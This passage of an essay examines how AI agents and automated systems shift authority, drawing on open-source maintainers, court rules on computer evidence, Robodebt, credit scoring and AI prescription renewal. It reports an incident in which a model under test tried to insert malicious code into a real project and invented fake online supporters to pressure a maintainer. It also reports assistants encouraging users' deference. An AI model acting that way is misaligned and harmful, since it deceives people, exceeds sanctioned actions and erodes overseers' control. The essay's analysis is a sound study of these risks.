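Shambaugh argues that the answer matters less than people think, because easy and untraceable harassment is bad either way. But it matters for norms who can be blamed. The news site Ars Technica published an article about the dispute with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. Readers protested, the site withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised under his own name, as someone with a career in journalism has good reason to do. The agent's operator gave what Shambaugh considered a half-hearted apology and lost an account that nobody could connect to them. An agent like this one can invoke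 a community's norms against its members, while the agent and its operator face few consequences for breaking those norms.

A ban also works only on agents the maintainers can recognise. Shambaugh told Weiss he had been lucky that this one had identified itself as an agent.

### Fake supporters

Agents in a British government test five months later were less open. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well AI models could carry out cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute gave the models access to the open internet and switched off some of their safety filters, as it often does to find out what a model can do. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems.

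Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found 19 instances of unsanctioned action by two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious instance, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes how the model also created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer into approving the code. AISI said it knew of no real-world harm.

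The matplotlib agent had argued openly that a norm was wrong, whereas the fake accounts gave a maintainer false evidence about what other people wanted. A volunteer who hears from several apparent users that a change is overdue may conclude that he is being unreasonable. Participants in Feng and colleagues' donation study seemed to respond similarly to a handful of chatbots, though they were deciding about a few dollars. A maintainer who gave in would keep his formal power to approve code, but whoever ran the accounts would have decided how he used it.

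AISI partly blamed its own set-up. Cyber Daily reports that a configuration error left the tasks with no apparent solution, which AISI thought had pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. AISI also hadn't told the models not to manipulate people, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. A human security tester would probably have assumed that she mustn't invent people to deceive a stranger. AISI had relied on a similar expectation of the models, which their behaviour didn't meet.

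Even so, AISI said that the agent's activity showed signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" and went further than it had anticipated. In October, AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack. An explicit rule might be enough to prevent a repeat if the model did not recognise that deceiving a maintainer was wrong, but it would do little if the model would have condemned the tactic when asked and used it anyway.

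The incident is good evidence that a current model can come up with fake supporters as a tactic without anyone suggesting it. We can be much less certain how often that would happen in ordinary use, with the safety filters on and a solvable task.

### Pressure by volume

Most of the AI-related pressure on gatekeepers is less dramatic than this. Shambaugh told Weiss that matplotlib now gets at least several times as many poor submissions as it used to, and that most still come from people using chatbots or agents rather than from agents working alone. These people don't have to attack or deceive the maintainers to put pressure on them, because each submission takes up some of a volunteer's time.

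The same pressure could build in science. Suppose researchers share papers on a public website without waiting for a journal, moderators screen the submissions, and AI helps double their number from 20,000 to 40,000 a month.

Nobody has challenged the moderators' right to reject papers. But if checking a paper takes five minutes, checking 40,000 papers a month takes more than 3,300 hours, and unless the number of moderators doubles along with the number of papers, each paper gets less attention or waits longer. Moderators can keep their right to reject papers and still lose much of their influence because they don't have time to read them.

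The moderators could respond by limiting each researcher to, say, two papers a month. Someone who can produce ten a month with AI would then have to choose two, so submitting a thin one might mean holding back a better one. By Spence's logic, this should make a submission slightly more informative again. But the limit would not affect someone who has gone from one paper a year to one a month, and co-authors could take turns submitting, so the total might keep rising.

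The maintainers of matplotlib and NumPy have responded to AI agents by asserting their authority, and they appear to have kept it. They are in a stronger position than the shop inspector. Nobody can add code to the official version of either library without the maintainers' permission, so a new rule takes effect at once. The inspector controls her stamp just as firmly, but the bank found another way to get what it wanted from her. The maintainers could be bypassed too. Anyone may copy matplotlib's code and start a rival version that accepts agents' contributions, and if users moved to it, Shambaugh's refusals would matter about as little as the inspector's.

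These two cases are also weak evidence of how gatekeepers usually respond, because firm responses are more likely to become public. A maintainer who approves code to avoid a hostile blog post has no reason to write about it. A maintainer who approves code because six strangers asked him to may never learn that all six were the same agent.

### Deference in ordinary conversations

Maintainers know that someone is pressuring them, but when people privately ask an assistant what to do, a change in whose advice they follow may go unnoticed outside the conversation. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service, from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had language models read the conversations. One model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical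 conversations, and a more capable model graded the rest.

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could lead her to believe that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her to put economic needs first when she cares more about the trees, or draft a public comment for her that doesn't express her real position.

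A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the study mainly rated the potential for disempowerment as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also checked the moderate and severe cases for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user who came back to say she regretted sending a message the assistant had written.

| Potential for | What counts as severe | Conversations rated severe | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
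|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The assistant confirms delusions or makes up information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgment to the assistant | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Distorted actions | The user leaves many decisions to the assistant, across different parts of life | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe potential for distorted beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about health, and less than 1 per cent of those about software.

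Most often, the assistant agreed too readily with what the user already believed, or judged someone's character after hearing only the user's side of a quarrel. It rarely made things up. Some users sent messages it had written, word for word, to partners and relatives. Some of them regretted it, and one theme in their regrets was "it wasn't me".

The grading is less precise than the percentages suggest. More than 95 per cent of the model's grades were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A model that graded every conversation "moderate" would be within one level on every conversation a person had graded mild, moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues point out that the figures for actual harm are probably too low, since people who regret following an assistant's advice often won't go back and tell it.

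The trend comes from a different set of conversations, those that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common over that period, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know why. Anthropic released new models around that time, but the people who leave ratings may also have changed, or may have come to trust AI with more personal matters.

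Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. In a separate test, a model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer. Training assistants on such preferences may teach them to encourage deference. Some users may want to defer, though, and a thumbs-up given at the time doesn't show whether they were glad of it a month later.

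### Whether private deference changes anyone's standing

Sharma and colleagues also looked for what they call authority projection, in which a user treats the assistant as a superior. They sorted 539 such conversations by the role the user gave the assistant, which was most often expert, mentor or adviser. Other users called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions, though some of this was role-play. Signs of severe distress in users appeared in about one conversation in 300, and severe authority projection was much rarer. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment, signs of actual harm became more common as authority projection increased.

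None of this gives the assistant institutional power. A man who asks Claude whether he may go out tonight gives it a lot of influence over his evening, but no court, bank or neighbour has to take its answer into account. In Searle's account, a status depends on collective acceptance, and a thousand people who each defer in private, unaware of one another, have not collectively accepted anything.

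They may still take power from someone else. For example, if a patient starts checking each prescription with an assistant and takes only the pills it approves of, the doctor can still prescribe as before but has less influence over what the patient takes. Some of the most dependent users in the study dismissed the idea that therapy or family could help. But the researchers saw only single conversations, so they couldn't tell whether these users had previously followed a therapist's advice, or whether any therapist had noticed a difference.

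The study's definition of disempowerment also leaves out power over other people. Sharma and colleagues distinguish being empowered in a situation from being in a favourable one, and note that even a prisoner can see his circumstances clearly and act on his own values. By that standard, the shop inspector is not disempowered as long as she understands that nobody wants her certificate any more. The definition covers an assistant's effects on its user's mind, so it misses her loss, which comes from how other people behave.

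People's private deference to an assistant could give it public authority if they began to cite it to one another and expected it to settle disputes. A possible sign of this is that some users relied on the assistant's verdicts to justify increasingly aggressive steps against neighbours, relatives and institutions. The transcripts don't show how the other parties responded. The assistant would have begun to gain that authority if they gave way because of its verdict, rather than dismissing it. To find out, researchers would have to follow such disputes beyond the conversations, or ask landlords and complaints offices how often people now quote an assistant to them and whether it helps.

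Assistants could also weaken the standing of the people who use them. Suppose the planning office in the forest example gets 500 fluent comments from residents, many of them suspiciously alike. Residents still have the right to comment, and the office still has to accept what they send. But officials who used to take a long letter as a sign that someone cared may now discount all the comments, including one that a woman spent her weekend writing, just as employers discounted tailored applications.

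## Legal records on whose decision counts

An official can usually decide how much weight to give a resident's letter. A court has less freedom with a machine's output, because rules of evidence and procedure set in advance what the output proves and who has to answer it. Judgments, inquiries and statutes record how these rules have changed and who gained or lost power as a result.

### The presumption that computers work

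Between 2000 and 2015, courts convicted more than 700 subpostmasters, the people who run Britain's local post offices, in cases that relied on an accounting system called Horizon. When Horizon showed more money than a branch had, the Post Office usually blamed the subpostmaster, although software faults could cause such shortfalls.

Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer's output in a criminal trial first had to meet a test in section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, said in February 2026 that a prosecutor had to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had been operating properly at the time, and that any faults had not affected the output (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

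Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought the test burdensome and believed that most computer errors were obvious or came from what people had typed in. Since the repeal took effect, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless somebody produces evidence that it wasn't, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

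Suppose Horizon shows that a branch should have £30,000, but its safe contains £26,000. The old rule would have required the Post Office to show that Horizon was working, whereas the new one required the subpostmaster to point to a fault in software that only the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, could examine. Formally, she had the same rights as before, since the prosecution still had to prove her guilt and she could still challenge its evidence.

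Her signature also counted against her. To open for the next accounting period, she had to declare that her accounts were correct, and she could not record in Horizon that she disputed a shortfall. If she declared a balance she knew was wrong, the Post Office could charge her with false accounting.

The Post Office gained the most from the repeal, because it investigated these cases and brought most of the prosecutions itself. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports that the Post Office had argued for the repeal to make private prosecutions easier.

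Even so, the presumption is probably less to blame than campaigners say. Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture, which was also faulty. Lord Beamish, who campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the Lords in March 2026 that there were fewer than 30 Capture cases, according to Parallel Parliament. Capture dates from the 1990s, when section 69 was still in force, so that section's test did not reliably protect people from faulty software.

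The test was also easy to meet. A certificate from someone responsible for the computer was enough, and in 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's testimony that a shop's tills had been working. A Post Office manager who believed in Horizon could have signed such a certificate in good faith. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, its main reason was that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. Many defendants could have used records of those problems to rebut the presumption. But the presumption made the failure easier, because the Post Office didn't have to look for faults before it went to court.

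Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024 but has not removed the presumption. Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69 and withdrew the amendment in February 2026 after the minister hinted at another solution. That solution was a change to court procedure. Baroness Kidron, another campaigner, called it a "quick fix" that did not address the presumption.

According to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026), members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of making prosecutors prove in every case that a computer had worked. The worry is reasonable, because a shoplifting trial might involve a till record, a time-stamped video and some text messages, and the prosecutor would need evidence about three computer systems before addressing the theft. The committee approved narrower changes for ministers to discuss with the peers. Its next set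 of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly took effect on 5 October and did not change the rules on hearsay evidence, where such changes would most likely appear.

### Debts that people had to disprove

Australia put a similar burden on welfare recipients without changing the law. Benefits depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, and the government had to establish that someone owed a debt before collecting it. When tax records did not match the income a recipient had reported, staff could ask employers for payslips and work out her earnings for each fortnight.

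In mid-2015, the Australian government launched the scheme that became known as Robodebt. Its software averaged a welfare recipient's earnings from tax records across fortnights, and the department asked the recipient to explain any mismatch with the income they had reported. If they did not reply or couldn't find their payslips, the department generally treated the average as their real income and billed them for the apparent overpayment.

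Suppose a student earned $1,300 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and received exactly the benefits she was entitled to for the other 13 fortnights. Her $16,900 in earnings, averaged over the whole year, comes to $650 a fortnight. If every dollar above $100 a fortnight reduced the benefit by 50 cents, the average would wrongly imply an overpayment of $275 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or $3,575 altogether.

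Some recipients had to find very old payslips to prove this. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, notes that the scheme covered payments going back to the 2010–11 financial year.

The New Daily (2023) reports that the responsible minister put the number of victims of Australia's Robodebt scheme at 433,000. The Prime Minister's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts it at more than 500,000. The New Daily also reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a Royal Commission, estimates that the illegitimate debts totalled $1.73 billion.

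The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the government persisted with the scheme from the end of 2016, when criticism was already heavy, until November 2019. The government then stopped raising debts from income averages alone, and in 2020 it settled a class action and reduced every debt based on averaging to zero. The scheme saved about $406 million but cost about $971 million to set up, run and unwind.

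The department gained power because a recipient's silence now counted in its favour. Recipients lost power, and so did the tribunal that heard their appeals. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous decisions while the scheme was running. But it did not publish decisions at that level, and each one settled only one person's debt, so the department could accept a loss and send the next recipient the same letter. The tribunal could still cancel any debt that came before it, but officials did not treat its rulings as a reason to change their default practice.

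In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that it could not base a debt on averaging alone. The law had therefore favored the recipients throughout, but for four years the default procedure had mattered more than the statute for anyone who didn't appeal.

### From conventional software to AI agents

Horizon and Robodebt both involved conventional software, not AI. Horizon kept accounts and had bugs, and a clerk could have done Robodebt's central calculation on paper. But the effect of deciding who has to disprove an output carries over to AI agents. If a court or an office assumes that an output is right, the person it harms needs evidence against it, whether the output came from simple arithmetic or a language model.

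AI could make that evidence harder to get. An engineer with access to Horizon could in principle find a bug and reproduce it, and anyone who knew about the averaging in Robodebt could show why it was wrong. But a language model can give different answers to the same question, and a false answer may look as plausible as a true one. On the other hand, a student who received a Robodebt letter today could ask an AI assistant to check the calculation and draft an appeal.

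Restoring section 69 would not solve the problem for AI, because a computer can operate properly while a language model running on it generates false information. Suppose an AI agent runs a delivery firm's rota and records that a driver refused three jobs, but the driver says nobody offered him any. The agent's log is the main evidence against him, and under a test like section 69 the firm might only have to show that its computers were working properly that day.

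A proposed American court rule, *Rule 707. Machine-Generated Evidence*, fits this case better. Machine output offered without an expert witness would have to meet the standard for expert testimony if a human witness giving the same evidence would have to meet it. The firm would then have to show that the agent based its conclusion on enough data and applied reliable methods reliably. The proposal exempts simple scientific instruments. The rule would help little if the log only recorded messages sent, but it could help if the agent had inferred from the driver's slow replies that he was refusing.

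### When a credit score becomes a decision

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. It was long unclear whether the article covered a firm that calculates a score but leaves the decision to someone else.

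The question of whose decision counts reached the EU's Court of Justice after a German woman was refused a loan. SCHUFA, a large credit agency, had given the lender a poor score for her. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. A lender could not explain a score it had not calculated, so if SCHUFA was right, nobody had to give her a useful answer.

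On 7 December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if a lender "draws strongly" on that score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The court rejected the argument by SCHUFA, the German agency in the case, that responsibility lay with the lenders who were its customers. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused almost all loan applications from consumers with poor scores. The ruling gave borrowers rights against the agency, including the right to contest a score and have a person review it where a legal exception allows the automated decision.

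Under this reasoning, a score's legal status depends on how much lenders rely on it. If they treated the same score as one consideration among many, it would be only information. This resembles Searle's view that a thing's status depends on how people treat it, except that here a court attaches duties to a status that its holder never wanted.

In the inspector's town, the judgment might help the baker. If the bank drew strongly on a score about him personally, he might be able to contest the score with the software firm, even if the firm treated its method as a trade secret. The inspector, who used to make the decision, would gain nothing, because Article 22 protects the people whom a decision affects.

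"Draws strongly" is also vague, and firms have an incentive to exploit that. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score plainly draws strongly on the score, but it is less clear whether a bank does so if it refuses 60 per cent of them and asks the rest for more documents. After the judgment, SCHUFA said that most of its customers regarded the score as important but not usually decisive on its own. An outsider can't easily check this without the banks' records. The Court of Justice made checking somewhat easier in February 2025, when it ruled in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how a firm actually used their data. It also held that a firm claiming trade secrecy must let a regulator or court weigh the claim.

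Legislators have since moved in the other direction. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make it easier for firms to use automated decisions for contracts, even where a person could have made the same decision. The UK has gone further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions came into force in February 2026 and allow organisations to make most significant decisions automatically. Organisations must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if asked. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data.

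Under the old rule, a British lender needed a particular justification before it could decide a loan application without human involvement. Now it can usually do so unless the applicant objects, so the main difference for applicants is that they have to act. Robodebt's recipients could also object, and most of the scheme's power came from the many who did not. The British rules are much fairer, since a lender's score isn't an unlawful debt and applicants can ask for a person to be involved. But how much power the rules leave applicants depends partly on how many know they can ask.

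### An AI system that renews prescriptions

American law has long allowed only licensed professionals to prescribe medicine. In January 2026, Utah made an exception for Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions online. According to the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), the exception covers renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for medicines that a licensed clinician has already prescribed.

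ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes how Doctronic's chatbot renews prescriptions. The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about her medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a local pharmacy. Otherwise it transfers her to a doctor at Doctronic's telehealth service. In the first phase, doctors review every renewal.

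Utah has agreed to set aside certain rules for one company, but it has not formally licensed the system. The agreement, published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), is a "grant of regulatory mitigation only" and not an endorsement. In practice this may differ little from licensing, because pharmacists treat the system's orders like any other prescription. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press, in an article carried by ABC News, that it amounts to "giving something that is not human a medical license". Federal law also restricts prescribing, but the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

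So far, the medical licensing board has probably lost more power than individual doctors have. Its head, Alan Smith, said that he and his colleagues learned of the programme from the news. Eleven members asked the state to halt it, and Smith summed up the reply as "no, you don't have a say in it". Medical Economics (2026) reports that the state kept the programme running. The board can still license and discipline doctors. People had assumed that nobody would start prescribing in Utah without its approval, but that expectation did not bind an office with the legal power to waive the rules. At the time, a five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversaw the programme.

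Doctronic gained a new line of business, and patients gained a way to renew a prescription without an appointment. This helps someone who would otherwise run out of blood pressure tablets, but the clinician who first prescribed them loses a chance to check on the patient and some influence over the patient's care.

The early results are encouraging but limited. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over five months the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and that reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In about 6 or 7 of every 100 cases, then, the system would have renewed a prescription that the reviewer would not have. *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) puts agreement at 97 per cent after a secondary review, which would lower the number of such cases to about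 2 in 100 if it applies to the same cases.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors and the sample was small, so the state has started an independent evaluation. According to slides from the State of Utah, clinicians agreed with the system about as often as with one another, most disagreements seemed to carry only mild risks, and one drug is no longer on the list. If doctors disagree among themselves that often, the system was probably not wrong every time they disagreed with it. But Yesil points out that agreement doesn't establish safety, because it doesn't show whether patients had fewer adverse reactions over time.

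By October 2026, the experiment had grown to include pilots by three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). Yesil says the new pilots include first prescriptions for acne. A first prescription is a bigger step than a renewal, which extends a decision that a clinician has already made. The state plans to reduce human review gradually if the systems meet its safety thresholds.

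### What a required signature preserves

Other legislatures have required a person to be involved in the decision. Since January 2025, a California law has barred health insurers' AI systems from denying, delaying or changing care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make those decisions. Insurers can still let software approve care automatically.

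It also prevents a denial from taking effect until a clinician makes it, unlike a rule under which a recommendation becomes final after ten days of silence. The clinician therefore has a real veto in law, but whether she uses it depends on how much time she has, what she can see of the patient's records, who employs her and what happens to her if she often disagrees with the software. She may also agree with it because a denial that follows its advice is easier to defend. Kentucky's judges may have followed bail recommendations for the same reason.

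In 2023, before the California law, ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American insurer, had signed off on more than 300,000 denials in two months with the help of a program that matched tests to diagnoses. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the program sped up payment for routine procedures. If the figures are right, the doctors had the power to decide each claim but almost never used it.

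Signing can even leave the signer worse off. The subpostmasters had to approve Horizon's accounts to keep their branches open, which made them responsible for figures they could not correct. A doctor who signs hundreds of AI-written denials a day could likewise face lawsuits from patients over decisions she had no time to make.

Some laws therefore regulate how the person decides as well as who signs. Arizona requires a medical director who denies a claim to use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. The British rules treat a decision as automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", so a decision would still count as automated if a clerk approved it without reviewing it. The SCHUFA judgment goes further, because it can make the credit score itself a decision even when a bank employee formally refuses the loan.

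These standards are hard to enforce using ordinary records. A reviewer who agrees with 97 per cent of an AI system's recommendations may be carefully checking a very good system, or she may have stopped reading them. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that doctors are still in the loop but "the AI is still doing all the work", which could be true in either case.

A regulator could distinguish them by adding some wrong recommendations to the reviewer's queue, with safeguards so that none reached a patient, and counting how many she caught. It could also have her decide some cases before seeing the AI system's recommendation. If she refused 15 per cent of renewals on her own but only 5 per cent after seeing a recommendation to approve, the recommendation would be changing her decisions, for better or worse. Insurers could run both tests themselves, but an insurer that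 saves money on denials has little reason to check whether its reviewers are missing wrong ones.

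## Historical cases in which written rules moved authority

Utah's exemption for Doctronic and California's rule on insurers' denials are too new for anyone to know who will gain power from them. Three older American rules, none involving AI, have had decades to take effect. State medical boards came to rely on rankings of medical schools, financial regulators wrote credit ratings into their rules, and Congress made federal judges follow sentencing guidelines. Each rule changed whose judgement other people had to accept, and the people who gained the most power were not the ones the rule was meant to help.

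### Medical schools after the Flexner report

In the early 1900s, the United States had more than 160 medical schools, and *The Xavier Ochsner College of Medicine* describes medical education at the time as unregulated. The Carnegie Foundation asked the educator Abraham Flexner to inspect the schools. According to *Demolishing the Myth of the Default Human That Is Killing Black Mothers*, he visited 155 of them in 18 months and held them to the standard of Johns Hopkins. In his 1910 report, he called for a thorough grounding in the basic sciences as well as clinical experience.

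Flexner had no power to close a school. The American Medical Association (AMA), the main doctors' association, had more influence because it ranked the schools. University of Houston's *The Flexner Report* explains that the Federation of State Medical Boards, founded in 1912, accepted the AMA's rankings as authoritative. If a state board licensed only graduates of well-ranked schools, a badly ranked school could still teach and grant diplomas, but students who wanted to practise would have no reason to pay its fees. The school would close even though no law required it to. Nearly half of the schools Flexner inspected did close.

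Reform was already under way before Flexner's report, however. E. Richard Brown's *Rockefeller Medicine Men* (1979), quoted in National History Day's *Public Reaction*, gives totals of 166 medical schools in 1904, 133 in 1910, 104 in 1915 and 76 in 1929. The country therefore lost between five and six schools a year both in the six years before the report and in the five years after it. Schmotzer (1979), a history of medical education, likewise traces the sources of reform to the years from 1865 to 1909. This makes it hard to credit one report with all the closures. The earlier closures are weaker evidence on whether rankings mattered, because the AMA set up its Council on Medical Education in 1904 and began inspecting schools before Flexner did.

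The AMA gained authority over who could train doctors, and its members gained protection from competitors. Newman argues that the AMA intended this from the start. He describes how it lobbied for state licensing boards in the late nineteenth century to hold back homeopaths, who treated patients with highly diluted substances, and eclectics, who used herbs.

Patients seem to have gained too. *Medical School Closures, Market Adjustment, and Mortality in the Flexner Report Era* (Clay, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared counties by their distance from medical schools that closed and by how many doctors those schools had produced. Closures within 300 miles reduced the number of doctors per person by 4 per cent, even though some doctors moved in or put off retirement. Infant mortality nevertheless fell by 8 per cent and other mortality by 4 per cent. Clay and colleagues suggest that the closures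 mainly removed badly trained doctors. If so, the AMA may have been right about many of the schools, even if it also wanted fewer competitors.

These are averages, and some people lost a good deal. Moehling and colleagues (2020), quoted in National History Day's *The Consequences of Reform*, found that the higher cost of training kept out "the 'poor boy' and the 'country boy'", so fewer new doctors went to the countryside. Black students and patients probably lost the most, because segregation kept most Black students out of the surviving schools.

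### The schools that trained Black doctors

Seven medical schools for Black students were open in 1910. Flexner recommended keeping two, Howard and Meharry. He called the other five "in no position to make any contribution of value", according to *HBCUs and the Production of Doctors*. All five had closed by 1923. From the 1940s to the 1960s, Howard and Meharry together trained about 90 per cent of the country's Black doctors.

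Campbell, Corral and colleagues (2020), in *Projected Estimates of African American Medical Graduates*, estimated how many more doctors the five schools would have trained by 2019. They started from each school's average number of graduates a year and assumed it would have grown steadily to at most 100. One version added about 0.9 graduates each year, the growth rate at Howard and Meharry. The other added 1.3, the rate at Morehouse, a Black medical school that opened much later. They made separate estimates for Leonard and West Tennessee, the only two of the five still operating in 1912.

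| Assumed growth | All five schools | Leonard and West Tennessee only |
|---|---|---|
| As at Howard and Meharry | 27,773 | 10,587 |
| As at Morehouse | 35,315 | 13,403 |
| None | about 3,100 | about 1,800 |

The last row multiplies each school's average by the number of years since it closed, and does not come from Campbell and colleagues. The five schools together had produced only about 30 doctors a year, so roughly nine tenths of the larger estimates come from assuming that small, poor schools would have become as big as Howard is now. That isn't absurd, since Howard and Meharry did grow, but it assumes that somebody would have paid for the growth.

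It is also uncertain how many of the five would have survived without Flexner. Seven other Black medical schools had already closed before 1910, after producing very few doctors. Campbell and colleagues note that enrolment at Black medical schools had been falling since 1906, when the Association of American Medical Colleges began to require a four-year high school diploma. Many Black students had no four-year high school to attend, so a requirement that sounded neutral had much the same effect as a bad ranking.

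Nobody reversed the change in who judged medical schools, and new schools have made up for only part of the loss. Morehouse opened in 1981, but when Campbell and colleagues wrote, none of the nearly 30 medical schools founded since 2000 was at a historically Black college. *The Disappearance of Black Men From Medicine* (Webb-Detiege, 2024) reports that Black men made up 2.7 per cent of American doctors in 1940 and 2.6 per cent in 2018. Many things besides the closures kept that share low, including segregated schooling and the cost of medical training.

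### Credit ratings in financial rules

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, gave some agencies' ratings legal effect. Its net capital rule requires brokers to hold enough money to pay their customers. The SEC let brokers hold less money against debt that had good ratings from what it called nationally recognized statistical rating organizations.

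Suppose a broker owns $10 million of a company's bonds and must hold 7 per cent of their value in capital if they are well rated, but 15 per cent if they aren't. A good rating reduces the capital the broker must hold by $800,000, even if the broker has studied the company for years and already knows it will repay. The company therefore has a reason to pay for a rating that adds no new information. Part of the value of a recognised agency's rating now came from the law, as it does with a surgeon's licence.

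Other American regulators used ratings too. In 2011, the Federal Reserve found that most of its references to ratings were in its capital rules for banks, according to Orrick's *Section 939A*, and the tax authorities also had references to remove. Each new reference gave companies another reason to get a rating and gave recognised agencies an advantage over unrecognised ones. The SEC had wanted a convenient way to tell safe debt from risky debt. Companies usually paid for their own ratings, so the agencies gained customers who could not easily do without them.

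The weakness of this arrangement became obvious in the 2008 financial crisis, when many highly rated mortgage securities failed. Lizarraga (2023), then an SEC commissioner, recalled that some federal regulations had required the use of ratings that turned out to be highly misleading.

### Taking the ratings out again

In 2010, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a broad reform of financial regulation. Section 939A of the act required federal agencies to replace every reference to credit ratings in their rules on creditworthiness with another standard, as the SEC's *Credit Rating Agencies* describes.

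This took a long time. According to Treasury & Risk's *SEC Moves to Remove Credit Ratings* (2011), the SEC voted unanimously in April 2011 to propose removing ratings from the net capital rule and several others. The final change to brokers' financial rules took effect in July 2014, according to the SEC's *Removal of Certain References to Credit Ratings* (2014). The SEC did not remove ratings from Regulation M, which restricts trading that could distort prices during a securities offering, until June 2023, nearly 13 years after the Act.

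De Pascalis (2016) argues in *Reducing regulatory reliance on credit ratings to address investors' over-reliance* that ratings are hard to remove from rules partly because it is difficult to find an alternative that everyone accepts. A regulator who deletes "highly rated" from a rule still has to say which bonds count as safe. If brokers get to decide, they will be tempted to call their own bonds safe. For Regulation M, the SEC chose a standard based on credit risk models, which Commissioner Lizarraga said would make evasion and manipulation less likely. The rule now relies on a statistical model instead of a rating agency's judgment, so whoever builds the model gains some of the influence the agencies had.

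It is harder to say how much investors still rely on ratings. Mollengarden argues that section 939A did not fit the problem, because Congress worried that investors trusted ratings too much but ordered changes to regulations. Pension funds whose own policies forbid buying badly rated bonds can keep those policies. The Act also does not bind foreign regulators. The law firm Chapman and Cutler notes that the international Basel standards for bank capital still use ratings to measure how risky a loan is, which American rules are not allowed to do.

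The agencies have therefore lost much of the power that American federal rules gave them, but probably far less of the power that comes from habit and a lack of alternatives. The number of deleted references doesn't measure either loss. A better test would compare borrowing costs for companies rated just above and just below the line between safe and risky debt. If the gap shrank after regulators removed the line from their rules, the rules had caused part of it. If the gap stayed the same, investors had mostly been relying on ratings for their own reasons.

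### Judges, prosecutors and the sentencing guidelines

Before 1987, a federal judge could choose almost any sentence within the wide limits Congress had set for a crime. The judge did not have to explain the sentence, and the defendant could rarely appeal it. Two people who had committed the same crime could get very different sentences from different judges. A parole board then decided when to release the defendant, on average after 58 per cent of the sentence, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's 2004 review of its own work.

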